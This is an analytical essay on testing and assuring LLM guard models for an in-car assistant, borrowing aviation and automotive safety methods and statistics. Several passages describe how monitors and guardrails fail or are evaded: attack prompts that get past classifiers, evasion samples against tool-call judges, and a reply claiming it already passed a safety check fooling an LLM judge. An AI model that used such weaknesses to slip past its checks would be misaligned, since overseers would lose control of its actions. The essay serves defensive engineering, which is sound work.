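The avoided objectives apply at level C, and the same group's *Runway Sign Classifier* addresses them for a system that finds and reads airport signs in camera images. A version that only informs the pilots could be level D, but the level C version supports cockpit warnings or automatic braking, for example when an aircraft is about to pass a holding-position sign without permission.

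The system runs two networks side by side, and the researchers made them as different as they could.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Type | YOLOv2, which finds and classifies signs in one stage | Faster R-CNN, which first proposes locations and then classifies them |
| Layers in the main part | 19 | 50 |
| Programming environment | MATLAB | Python |
| Source of images | FlightGear flight simulator | X-Plane flight simulator |

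Different people developed the two networks. The researchers argue that with this arrangement, each network needs to meet only level D for the system to reach level C.

Each network names the sign and draws a rectangle around it. An ordinary program, the safety monitor, then compares the results. It divides the area the rectangles share by the total area they cover. If this overlap is below 0.32, or if the networks name different signs, the monitor marks the output as invalid. The threshold is lenient, because two rectangles of equal size still pass when one is shifted sideways by half its width, which gives an overlap of 0.33.

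The threshold was set at 0.32 to keep the system's output available more than 95% of the time. The average overlap on the test images was 0.66. The threshold therefore reflects how often the networks disagree. How often they agree on a wrong answer matters more for safety, but the paper does not report it.

The paper then examines 23 objectives that level C adds to level D. According to its summary, the project met 14 directly, covered four by testing the networks instead of the final flight code, and justified five by the architecture. In the detailed list, however, only four are justified by the architecture, and the fifth is marked out of scope.

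| Treatment | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Met directly | 14 | Reviewers confirmed that the high-level requirements are verifiable; tests of the networks showed that the algorithms are accurate |
| Covered at the level of the network | 4 | The final code complies with the low-level requirements |
| Justified by the two networks and the monitor | 4 | Derived requirements; tracing to high-level requirements; test coverage of low-level requirements; statement coverage |
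| Left out of scope | 1 | Test coverage of how parts of the code pass data and control to each other |

The researchers reinterpreted some of the objectives counted as "met directly". Reviewers cannot read a network as they would read ordinary low-level requirements, so the researchers tested the networks instead. They also had colleagues review the networks for conformity to design standards, but a reviewer can check only the layout of the layers this way, not the weights.

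The researchers did not measure statement coverage because they considered it unrepresentative. They argue that if one network contains unintended behaviour, the other will probably disagree and the monitor will suppress the output. They therefore rely on protection from outside the component instead of evidence about its internals. This is reasonable, but an aviation authority would still have to accept it. They note that the European agency's 2023 guidance on machine learning has no objectives corresponding to the four objectives that rely on the architecture.

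### From airport signs to conversations

If the hazard is no worse than minor, the DAL D argument is the easiest to apply to a guard model, because the argument depends more on the standard's structure than on what the network does.

The data management from the runway study also transfers in part. The researchers tagged each image with the conditions it showed and linked every tag to a written requirement. They could then see from a chart of the links which conditions had few images. One set had 228 images in fair weather but only 48 in snow. A guardrail team could check for similar gaps by tagging each conversation with a part of its domain coverage model. This check would be less complete, because nobody can divide the ways of hinting at sleepiness as neatly as distance. The runway team could divide distance into bands between 10 and 16 metres and know that nothing in between was missing.

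Two guard models with a monitor would give weaker protection than the two image networks do. The image networks are unlikely to draw a rectangle around the same spot and read the same sign by chance. A guard model often answers only "safe" or "unsafe", and two that guessed at random would agree half the time. Having each guard model also name the category of harm and mark the dangerous sentence would give the monitor more to compare. The runway team also had separate sets of images from two simulators, whereas developers often build guard models from general language models that may have learned from much of the same text.

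Disagreement also has worse consequences in a car. If the runway system gives no output, the pilots can still look out of the window. If the monitor withheld 5% of the assistant's answers, the limit the runway team accepted, drivers would lose 50,000 answers a day.

The runway study proposes running the same inputs through the trained network and the final code on the aircraft and comparing the results, which ISO 26262 calls a back-to-back test. Salay and Czarnecki marked this test as not applicable to machine learning, presumably because they saw no separate model to compare with the code. It would work well for a guard model, which often has two versions to compare because developers may round its weights to fit it into a car's computer. The team could run 10,000 recorded conversations through both versions and examine every conversation on which the verdicts differ.

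## How much testing supports a claim about a guardrail

A test shows how a guard model handled one request, but validation concerns the requests drivers will make after release. A reviewer can predict how a rule filter will handle those requests by reading its code. If the filter refuses a mode change at 5.01 km/h and the code only compares the speed with a limit, it will also refuse at 90 km/h. Nobody can read a guard model's weights this way, so its developer has to treat the tests as a sample and estimate the miss rate from them.

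### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a team runs *n* hazardous requests and the guard model blocks them all. If its true miss rate is *p*, and the requests are independent draws from real use, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A short test is weak evidence of a low miss rate, because a guard model that misses 1% of hazardous requests would still block all 100 in a 100-request test 37% of the time.

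The team therefore looks for the highest miss rate, *p*, at which *n* tests would still have at least a 5% chance of producing no misses. The 5% threshold is a convention. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/*n* for large *n*. After 2,995 tests without a miss, the team can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 1 in 1,000. Here, 95% confidence means that if the true rate were higher, a test of this size would produce at least one miss more than 95% of the time.

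After a single miss, the team needs more tests to support the same claim. It has to add the chance of exactly one miss, *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, to the left side of the equation, which raises the bound to about 4.74/*n*.

| Claimed miss rate, at most | Tests needed with no miss | Tests needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 5,990 | 9,486 |
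| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 |

With one miss in 2,995 tests, the team could claim only that the miss rate is below about 1 in 630. The team should also fix the number of tests and permitted misses in advance. If it keeps testing until the figures look good, the true confidence is lower than 95%.

Retraining the guard model to remove the miss does not make the original claim valid again. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, and that only a long new run without failure restores confidence. This applies even more to a guard model, because retraining can change its verdicts on unrelated requests. The team would have to start counting again with new requests, because the model has now learned from the one it missed.

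Repairs also bring diminishing returns. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the frequent faults first, so later repairs remove rarer ones. A team that retrains a guardrail on phrasings the guardrail missed should expect the same pattern.

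### Why testing cannot show extreme reliability

Butler and Finelli start from the same formula in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993. They consider a system that may fail with probability one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. A single copy on test would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

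Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion using Bayesian reasoning, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it. If the observer starts with no useful knowledge, a program that has run for some time without failure has an even chance of running as long again before it fails. By this reasoning, a guard model that has blocked 2,995 hazardous requests in a row has roughly a 50% chance of missing at least one of the next 2,995. This is consistent with the zero-failure bound, which also allows a miss rate of 1 in 1,000.

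Evidence about the development process adds only limited support. If a company's method has succeeded on all *n* of its previous products, and nobody knew beforehand how good the method was, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success on the next product at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After eight successful guard models, that is 90%. Even that figure holds only if the ninth guard model resembles the first eight and the company knows that the earlier ones met their targets.

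In a passage that Lohn quotes, DO-178C warns that nobody can quantify the likelihood of a software error as they would a random hardware failure. IEC 61508, by contrast, highly recommends probabilistic testing for validation at its strictest level, though another part of the standard acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is hard, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

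Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which revisits their earlier paper, argue that good development practice is mainly evidence that software may contain no faults at all. It is weak evidence of how often the software fails if it does contain some. Citing good practice can therefore be useful for the mirror rule, which might be perfect, but it is nearly useless for a guard model whose developer already knows that it makes mistakes.

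### Which guardrail claims are within reach

Butler and Finelli note that a system needs far less testing time if it receives inputs rarely in service but engineers can test it quickly. Assuming each test takes a tenth of a second, they calculate that the expected testing time before the first failure is 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, 1.32 years for one that receives an input a day, and 16 days for one that receives an input a month. They set systems with such infrequent inputs aside because these are not usually real-time systems.

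A guard model is a system of this kind if one counts only hazardous requests. In the invented fleet, a car produces one in about 5,000 hours of driving. Butler and Finelli's formula then gives a wait of a little over two days. An hourly target that would be impractical to test for flight controls can correspond to a miss rate that a team can test. To meet the ASIL B figure of 10⁻⁷ per hour driven, the guard model may miss one hazardous request in 2,000. Showing that it meets this rate takes 5,990 tests without a miss, or 100 minutes at one second per test.

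Establishing the right answers is the slow part of testing. Butler and Finelli note that checking whether a program's answer is correct often takes longer than running the program. If three people each spend a minute on every test item, 5,990 items take 300 hours of work, which is feasible for a carmaker. Lohn's approximate figure for ASIL D, 10⁻⁸ per hour, would require about 60,000 items and 3,000 hours. The figure for aviation's level A, 10⁻⁹, would require about 600,000 items and 30,000 hours, or 15 years' work for one person.

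Long before that, disputed labels limit the claim more than the number of tests does. Littlewood and Strigini observed the same shift in ordinary software. Faster computers have made very long tests feasible, so the remaining doubt is about the test equipment and the oracle (the means of deciding whether each answer is right).

Real hazardous requests are also scarce. If two of the fleet's 100 daily hazardous requests come from sleepy drivers, collecting 5,990 such requests would take more than eight years. The team has to write most of its tests or generate them with an LLM, so the numbers in the table depend on how closely these tests resemble real drivers' requests.

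A team can realistically claim a failure rate of 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 for one named category of harm, and 1 in 2,000 with care. To claim 1 in 10,000, it would need an unusually clear policy and almost no disputes between labellers. It could not support a claim of one in hundreds of thousands for free conversation. These limits are judgements about this example, and what a team can show depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence it wants. Littlewood and Strigini said in 2011 that they had never set a general limit, although readers have often credited them with one of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands.

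### Rare hazards and false alarms

Even when a guard model has a low error rate, most of its blocks can be mistakes. Suppose the assistant's guard model has a miss rate of 1% and a false alarm rate of 0.5%. On an average day, it produces these results.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous requests | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 5,000 | 994,900 | 999,900 |

Only 99 of about 5,100 blocks are correct, or roughly 2%. The cause is the low prevalence of hazards, which make up only one request in 10,000. If *m* is the miss rate, *f* the false alarm rate and *q* the prevalence, the share of correct blocks is

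(1 − *m*)*q* ÷ [(1 − *m*)*q* + *f*(1 − *q*)].

Reducing the miss rate to zero would add only one correct block a day, so the share of blocks that are correct would stay at about 2%. To raise that share to half, the team would have to cut the false alarm rate to about 1 in 10,000.

Whether 2% is acceptable depends on what happens after a block. With 5,000 wrong blocks a day among 500,000 cars, each driver meets one about every 100 days. That is tolerable if the assistant merely adds a suggestion to take a break, but not if the driver has asked how to stop the car. Sending every block to a human reviewer would also be costly, because two minutes per block adds up to about 170 hours of review a day.

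False alarms are easy to measure. Almost all recorded traffic is harmless, so the team can run a day's requests through the guard model and review only those it blocks. The fleet produces 30,000 harmless requests in about 43 minutes. If the guard model blocks none of them, that is enough to support a claim that its false alarm rate is at most 1 in 10,000. Misses are much harder to find, because the one hazardous request that got through is among 994,900 harmless ones.

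### Measured rates

Yuxu Ge's *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* reports how often guard models that check an agent's tool calls allow malicious calls and block harmless ones. Each guard model received a task and a proposed call, and decided whether to allow the call. The main test used 457 malicious calls and 464 harmless ones, in Chinese and in a machine translation into English. The table shows three of the five guard models, and a cascade in which GPT-4o-mini re-examines the calls that Qwen3.5-9B blocks. Ge calculated the last column assuming that 1% of calls are malicious.

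| Judge | Miss rate (Chinese / English) | False alarm rate (Chinese / English) | Correct share of blocks at 1% prevalence (Chinese / English) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.5% / 5.0% | 34.1% / 23.7% | 2.8% / 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.8% / 1.5% | 9.7% / 20.1% | 9.3% / 4.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.0% / 4.6% | 3.2% / 12.3% | 22.7% / 7.3% |
| Cascade | 8.1% / 7.4% | 1.9% / 6.7% | 32.8% / 12.3% |

The prevalence of malicious calls affects the share of blocks that are correct more than the choice of judge does. When half the calls are malicious, as in the test set, 96.7% of GPT-4o-mini's blocks in Chinese are correct. At a prevalence of 5% the share is 60.5%, and at 1% it is 22.7%. At the invented fleet's prevalence of 1 in 10,000, it would be about 0.3%. Ge takes 1% as typical of deployed systems but gives no data for it, so a developer would have to measure the prevalence in their own traffic.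 Ge concludes that such a judge should not be the only gatekeeper, and relies on a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a call can do, to contain the malicious calls the judge misses.

Compared with Qwen3.5-9B alone, the cascade reduces the false alarm rate in Chinese from 34.1% to 1.9% but more than doubles the miss rate. It also takes almost three seconds per call, which is a long time for a driver to wait.

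The test samples are too small to support strong claims. Qwen2.5-14B missed about eight of the 457 malicious calls in Chinese, so its true miss rate could be around 3%. Even catching all 457 would only support a claim that the miss rate is below about 1 in 150. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini caught all 100 cases from InjecAgent, an independent benchmark, but Ge's 95% interval still allows a miss rate of up to 3.6%. A trial of the complete system used only 50 harmless calls. The judge wrongly blocked eight of them (16%, with an interval of 7% to 29%).

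Some of the labels may also be wrong. An LLM generated the samples, and Ge checked 108 of the 1,081 in the full benchmark by hand and agreed with every label. By the zero-failure bound, up to 2.7% of the labels could still be wrong, which is more than Qwen2.5-14B's miss rate. Stronger judges might also do better than the ones tested, which were small models or, in GPT-4o-mini's case, a version from 2024.

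Anthropic has published results for two generations of its constitutional classifiers, guard models trained on examples that an LLM generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. They are mainly meant to stop a model from helping with weapons of mass destruction. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), about 10,000 machine-generated attack prompts succeeded 86% of the time against an unguarded model and 4.4% against a guarded one. The guarded model's refusal rate on Anthropic's ordinary user traffic was 0.38 percentage points higher.

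Anthropic reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic for the successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). With that false alarm rate and a miss rate of 1%, about one in six of the invented assistant's blocks would be correct, instead of one in 50. Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking the system and found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. The attempts were not independent draws from real use, and someone who finds a weakness can use it again, so this result does not establish a miss rate of 1 in 198,000.

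### Whether the tests resemble use

The zero-failure bound assumes that the test requests are independent and come from the same source as the requests in service. Guardrail tests often break both assumptions.

Suppose the team writes 300 situations involving sleepy drivers and has an LLM reword each one ten times. This produces 3,000 tests, but the guard model will probably treat the ten versions of a situation alike. If it always did, the team would have only 300 independent tests, and passing them all would support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. When results are only partly correlated, survey statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*, where *k* is the number of versions and *r* is the correlation between their results. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 tests are equivalent to about 545 independent ones.

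The second assumption concerns where the tests come from. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a reliability figure always refers to a particular environment, and that nobody knows how to convert it to another. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) applies sampling theory to image-recognition test sets. People who build these sets usually choose some categories and fill each with whatever pictures they can find. Survey researchers call this quota sampling, and it gives reliable estimates only under conditions that are hard to check, such as nearly random selection within each category.

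Several of the biases that Goldman and Tsotsos list have counterparts in guardrail tests. People pose when they know someone is photographing them, and similarly, a volunteer pretending to be tired may speak more clearly than a tired driver. Pictures from the top of a search page are easy to collect but atypical, as are the first phrasings an engineer thinks of. Adding more tests of the same kind leaves such a bias in place and makes the team more confident in a wrong figure.

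A carmaker with permission to keep the assistant's requests could test its guardrail on a random sample of them. Goldman and Tsotsos conclude that there is little statistical foundation for judging models by withheld test sets at all, which goes too far for a guardrail tested this way. They describe a similar exception themselves, in which a hospital tests a model on every X-ray it took in a year. The result holds for that hospital if its X-rays change little from year to year. The size of the population hardly matters if the sample is random, although Goldman and Tsotsos emphasize the huge number of possible images. A random sample of 2,995 hazardous requests supports the same claim whether drivers make a million such requests or a billion.

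However, a recorded sample covers only past use. Suppose the carmaker starts selling in a new country, and 5% of hazardous requests now arrive in a language the team never tested. If the guard model misses 40% of those requests, these misses alone bring the overall miss rate to at least 2%, which is 20 times the rate of 1 in 1,000 that the team claimed.

Ge's results suggest that such gaps are realistic. On plugins that secretly do more than they declare, GPT-4o-mini caught 94% of the English cases but only 75% of the Chinese ones. Translation also made the English tests too easy. When Ge tried 40 cases written directly in English, three judges detected 12 to 18 percentage points fewer than on the translated cases. The size of the drop is uncertain with so few cases, but all three judges did worse.

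New topics have a similar effect. Lohn notes that developers usually take the withheld test set from the same collection as the training data, although many situations in service will differ from both. In his experiments, performance fell gradually as inputs became less familiar. A team may therefore see no clear sign that a conversation has moved beyond what it tested, which is one reason to keep measuring the guard model's performance after release.

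Results on a fixed set of attacks overstate how well a guardrail protects against people who adapt to it. In a small trial, three judges caught only 50% to 63% of 30 samples that Ge wrote to evade detection.

### What randomized smoothing guarantees

Dong and colleagues want guarantees with a stated bound. They cite a scale that rates the strength of verification methods from 0 to 10. Common attacks reach level 1, some forms of systematic testing reach level 5 or 6, and sampling methods with statistical guarantees, including randomized smoothing, reach levels 7 to 9. The scale ranks methods by the kind of guarantee they give, but the usefulness of a guarantee for a guardrail depends on what it covers.

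Randomized smoothing, the majority vote over randomly changed copies of an input, was developed for images, where the changes are added noise. If a share *s* of the noisy copies, more than half, receives the same verdict, no change to the input smaller than σ × Φ⁻¹(*s*) can overturn that verdict. σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If σ is 0.5 and 90% of the copies agree, the guaranteed distance is 0.64. The developer can only estimate *s* from a sample. If all of 1,000 sampled copies agree, then by the zero-failure bound *s* is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence.

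Text requires a different kind of noise, and one method hides most of the message's words at random. Suppose a sleepy driver's message has 20 words, and the guard model receives only four at a time. A replaced word appears in a fifth of the possible selections, and the verdicts on the rest stay the same. If more than 70% of the selections originally led to "dangerous", more than half still will after one word is replaced. For two replaced words, the required share is 87%. For three, even 100% is not enough, because the replaced words could change the verdict on more than half of the selections.

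The guarantee holds for any replacement of that size, no matter who makes it or how they choose it. But it applies only if the car runs the smoothed guard model in service, with hundreds of evaluations for each request. The model also has to classify fragments of messages, and four words from a message about heavy eyelids on the motorway may not mention tiredness.

More fundamentally, smoothing guarantees that the verdict stays constant under small changes to a message, but the verdict may still be wrong. If the guard model wrongly passes a message, the same calculation can guarantee that it will pass every close variant. A guarantee that covers one replaced word also forces the same verdict on "not tired" and "very tired", even though they differ in meaning.

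### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction deals with new inputs instead of altered ones. Dong and colleagues suggest using it to account for an LLM's uncertainty, and it can also set a guard model's blocking threshold. Developers collect hazardous requests that they did not use in training and record the danger score the guard model gives each one. With 999 such requests and a permitted miss rate of 1%, they set the threshold at the tenth-lowest score and block every request that scores at or above it.

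If the next hazardous request comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The score falls below the threshold only if it takes one of the lowest ten places, which has a probability of 1%. This holds for any guard model, even a bad one, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

For a miss rate of 1 in 2,000, the method needs 1,999 requests, with the threshold at the lowest score. That is about a third of the 5,990 tests in the earlier table, but the guarantee is weaker because it applies only to the average miss rate over all the sets of requests the team might have collected. For the set the team did collect, there is a 37% chance that the true miss rate is above 1 in 2,000. To reduce that chance to 5%, the team needs 5,990 requests, as before.

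The method also does not limit false alarms. If one hazardous request in the set gets a very low score, the threshold has to drop to match it, and the guard model may then block a large part of the harmless traffic. An overall guarantee also does not protect each category of harm, so the team would need a separate set of requests from sleepy drivers.

Conformal prediction depends on exchangeability, which means that swapping collected requests with future ones would not change the probabilities. A random sample of recorded requests meets this condition as long as drivers' habits stay the same. It fails when drivers in a new country start using the assistant, or when an attacker chooses requests because they score low.

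## Independence between the model and its guardrail

Safety engineers build reliable systems from less reliable parts, and they also pair a component they cannot assure with one they can. Both methods work only if the two components fail independently. For example, if tests support a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 for each of two guard models, using both in sequence can be expected to miss one hazardous request in a million only if their misses are independent.

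### Splitting an integrity level

The ISO 26262 version of the method is ASIL decomposition. A team replaces one safety requirement with two redundant ones and assigns them to separate elements, each of which must be able to achieve the safety goal on its own. The elements may then have lower ASILs than the original requirement. Part 9 of the standard (ISO, 2018) covers both decomposition and the analysis of dependent failures.

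| Level of the safety goal | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | C(D) + A(D), B(D) + B(D) or D(D) + QM(D) |
| C | B(C) + A(C) or C(C) + QM(C) |
| B | A(B) + A(B) or B(B) + QM(B) |
| A | A(A) + QM(A) |

The letter in brackets is the level of the safety goal, and the letter before it sets how rigorously engineers develop the element. If QM counts as 0 and A to D count as 1 to 4, the two levels in each pair add up to the original level, so No Magic's modelling tool fills in the second level once the engineer has chosen the first.

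The conditions for ASIL decomposition are harder to meet. Both elements must address the same safety goal and enter the same safe state, according to *Experience with ASIL Decomposition* (2011). For the assistant's mirror rule, the safe state is a mirror that stays unfolded. According to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), both requirements keep the original ASIL if the team cannot find sufficiently independent elements.

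There is little choice among the splits when the primary model is an LLM. B(D) + B(D) would require the primary model to meet ASIL B, and its developer has no accepted way to show that it does. The primary model therefore has to take the QM share and the guardrail has to meet the full ASIL, so decomposition makes the guardrail no easier to assure. In a question on fs-micro, a functional safety website, an engineer describes the consequence of this split for ASIL B, where only the safety mechanism can detect a fault and bring the system to a safe state.

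A team might also split the guardrail's own level between two guard models, at A(B) each. Each model could then be developed less rigorously, but the split would not justify multiplying their miss rates. *ASIL Decomposition* (2013), written by people who helped to develop the standard, states that decomposition concerns systematic failures and does not lower the targets for random hardware failures. It adds that companies have applied the method in ways that do not always match its intent.

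ARP4754, a guideline for developing aircraft systems, similarly allows two independent level B functions to replace one level A function. The runway sign classifier used the same kind of argument to reach level C with two level D networks.

### Interference and common causes

Two components can fail together in two ways. In a cascading failure, a fault in one component causes the other to fail. In a common-cause failure, something outside both components causes both to fail at once. ISO 26262 defines "freedom from interference" as the absence of cascading failures that could violate a safety requirement. Independence also requires the absence of common-cause failures.

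If the assistant's primary model and rule filter run on the same computer, the primary model could occupy the processor for so long that the filter finishes checking a call only after the mirrors have folded. The primary model could also overwrite the memory that holds the filter's list of permitted functions. Engineers have standard remedies for both problems, such as reserving processor time for the filter, using hardware to protect regions of memory, and refusing any call that the filter has not checked in time.

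An LLM can also interfere with the guard model through its output, which the guard model has to read. If a reply states that it has already passed a safety check, an LLM judge may approve the reply because of that claim. Memory protection does not prevent this. The rule filter is unaffected because it reads only the function call and the speed.

Engineers use dependent-failure analysis to find common causes of failure. They list what the components share and ask whether a fault in any shared element could make both components fail. For the primary model and the guard model, the list might begin like this.

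| Shared item | How both could fail | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Speech transcript | The software hears "nodding off" as "nodding along", so neither model learns that the driver is tired | Give the guard model a second transcript from different software |
| Base model or training text | Both treat an unusual phrase for sleepiness as harmless | Build the guard model from a different base model and compare their mistakes |
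| Written policy | The policy forgets drivers whose medicine makes them drowsy | Ask people who did not write it to check it against the hazard analysis |
| Computer | It overheats and both models stop | Play a fixed message when no verdict arrives |

If the model and its guardrail run on the same computer, engineers can use conventional methods to keep one fault from disabling both. Shared training text is the most difficult dependence to remove, because few carmakers know what text the base models were trained on.

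### Run-time assurance

In aviation, run-time assurance applies the same idea to a function that is too complex to verify fully. A monitor detects when the aircraft is approaching a safety limit, and a switch then transfers control to a simple recovery function. For example, if a neural network steers an aircraft too far from the centreline of a taxiway, the monitor detects the deviation and the recovery function applies the brakes. Engineers assure the monitor, the switch and the brakes to the required level, and the network can remain unverified as long as it cannot interfere with them.

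The monitor has to measure the danger without relying on the network, and early enough for the brakes to work. The recovery function also has to be safe whenever the switch might activate it. The in-car assistant has a suitable recovery function even for dangerous advice, since it can always play a recorded suggestion to stop and rest, but it lacks a simple monitor that can detect when to play it.

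*Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) proposes putting LLMs under runtime verification, in which a monitor checks a running system against formal rules. An LLM could help translate requirements into rules or predict what might happen next, but Ferrando insists that monitors still be built and enforced formally. If the LLM's suggestions prove unreliable, the monitor discards them and continues with its ordinary rules. The paper reports no experiments, but its design keeps the LLM out of the part that engineers have to assure.

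Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a monitor called FAME on a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images. For FAME, engineers write a rule about signals over time, and a program turns it into monitoring code. The rule in the test required the network's confidence to be above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames for any object it classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead.

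In 100 simulated drives with rain, glare, fog or obstructions, the network failed the safety requirement 31 times, and FAME detected 29 of the failures. In one, low sun hid a pedestrian from the network for 12 frames, and the monitor raised an alarm because a person it had been tracking disappeared. FAME raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary drives and used less than 0.1% of the network's processor time. But with only 31 failures, a 95% interval for its miss rate extends to about 21%.

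Both misses happened because the network confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and the rule applied only to objects labelled as pedestrians. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and suggest adding a rule that a true pedestrian must never be labelled "statue". A simulator can check that rule because it records which objects are pedestrians. A car would need another source for that information, such as a second sensor with its own software.

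Yang and Wang also present FAME as ASIL decomposition, in which the network performs an ASIL D function and the monitor needs only a lower level, such as ASIL B. The permitted splits do not support this. A monitor at B(D) needs a partner at B(D), so the network would have to meet ASIL B. If the network stays at QM, the monitor has to meet ASIL D. In either case, the monitor would have to achieve the safety goal on its own, which it cannot do while it depends on the network's labels.

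### The effect of a shared cause

If two guard models each miss 1% of hazardous requests and their misses are independent, both miss 1% × 1% of those requests, or one in 10,000.

Suppose a tenth of each model's misses have a cause that affects both models, such as a phrase for sleepiness that neither recognises. These shared misses affect 0.1% of hazardous requests. Each model's other misses affect 0.9%, and they coincide by chance in 0.9% × 0.9% = 0.0081% of hazardous requests. Both models therefore miss the same 0.1081% of hazardous requests, or about 1 in 925. Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model, where beta is the shared fraction of misses.

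The table applies it to the invented fleet, with its 36,500 hazardous requests a year.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Requests that both models miss | Misses per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 4 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 7 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 39 |
| 50% | 1 in 199 | 183 |
| All | 1 in 100 | 365 |

Adding more guard models helps little. If a third model had the same weakness, the figure in the 10% row would improve only to about 1 in 1,000, because all three would still miss the same inputs. The team would gain more by finding the phrases that all three miss.

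The team can measure the dependence by giving both models the same hazardous requests and counting those that both miss. In 5,990 requests, the number needed earlier to support a claimed miss rate of 1 in 2,000, independent models would share an average of 0.6 misses. If a tenth of the misses had a common cause, they would share about 6.5, so a test of this size would probably detect this much dependence. But to claim that the pair misses at most 1 in 10,000, the team would need almost 30,000 requests without a shared miss, the same number as for a single guard model.

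### Do language models make the same mistakes?

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. Leaving out questions whose answers the models might have seen in training made almost no difference. The paper concludes that asking all three models is only slightly more informative than asking one.

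For comparison, the paper cites earlier research that found a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some correlation is natural in forecasting, because a surprising event makes almost everyone wrong in the same direction. Part of the models' 0.77 correlation may therefore come from the questions, and the gap between models and people would be more convincing if both had answered the same ones.

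If the misses of two guard models also had a correlation of 0.77, and each model missed 1% of hazardous requests, both would miss about 1 in 130, so the second model would add very little. This is only an illustration, because forecasting is a different task from judging safety.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions with three wrong options each, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if the models had picked a wrong option at random. In a larger dataset with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% at random.

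These percentages cannot replace the shared fraction in the earlier calculation, because they cover only the questions that both models got wrong and do not show how often both are wrong. They also mean little for guard models that answer only "safe" or "dangerous", because two such models always give the same answer when both are wrong.

The study is more useful as a warning about choosing a second model. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often in their errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. A carmaker that buys the best model from each of two suppliers may therefore get less diversity than it expects. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the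 questions that both got wrong.

Kim and colleagues also used models as judges of other models' answers. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given. A guard model could make the same mistake with the primary model's replies. If both models treat opening a window as enough to keep a tired driver awake, the primary model will recommend it and the guard model will approve the recommendation.

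The guard model's test set should therefore include dangerous replies written by the primary model. Suppose the guard model misses 1% of dangerous replies written by testers but 10% of those written by the primary model. A team that measured only the first rate would expect one miss for every 100 dangerous replies in service, when the actual number would be ten.

### When a model guards itself

Dependence is greatest when a developer asks the primary model to check its own reply. Both steps use the same weights and usually the same conversation, so a misunderstanding in the first can easily carry over to the second. The check may still catch careless mistakes, but a safety team could not treat it as an independent safeguard.

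A separate guard model is less dependent, but the word "guardrail" can make it sound more independent than it is. When the University of York announced its white paper *AI Guardrails* (2024), it asked whether guardrails are an over-simplistic view of how to control AI risks, and how safety engineering could help make the controls more specific. Unlike a steel roadside barrier, which stops a car without having to recognise that the car is in danger, a guard model has to recognise the danger first, and it can make the same mistake as the model it watches.

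Workplace safety has long used a more specific ranking called the hierarchy of controls. The best option is to remove the hazard, followed by substituting something less dangerous, adding engineered protection, changing procedures and giving people protective equipment. In the car, removing mirror control from the functions the assistant may call would rank above filtering the calls, which would rank above a warning in the owner's manual. A team that starts by choosing a guard model may overlook better options.

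An independent check is much easier to build for some systems than for others. If an AI plans a drone's route, ordinary code can compare the drone's position with the boundary of a no-fly zone, using a satellite receiver that works independently of the AI. A triage chatbot helps decide how urgently a patient needs care, but no such instrument can establish whether a patient who types "my chest feels heavy" is having a heart attack. A component that checks the chatbot's answer needs much the same knowledge of language and medicine as the chatbot, and may have learned it from the same text.

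### Several layers around one model

*An Inline Guardrail Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Dewangan and Msahli, 2026) describes Guarded-V2X, which combines several safeguards for LLMs that summarise traffic messages or advise road operators. Direct control of vehicles is out of scope. Hand-written patterns and a small classifier screen each message. The LLM may consult only signed documents and must give its decision in a fixed data format. Several judges then vote on the result.

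The judges receive only the type of action, a risk score and the name of the tool that the LLM has selected. An attacker's text therefore never reaches them, which removes one way of defeating every layer at once. But if the risk score comes from the classifier, the classifier's errors also affect the judges' decisions.

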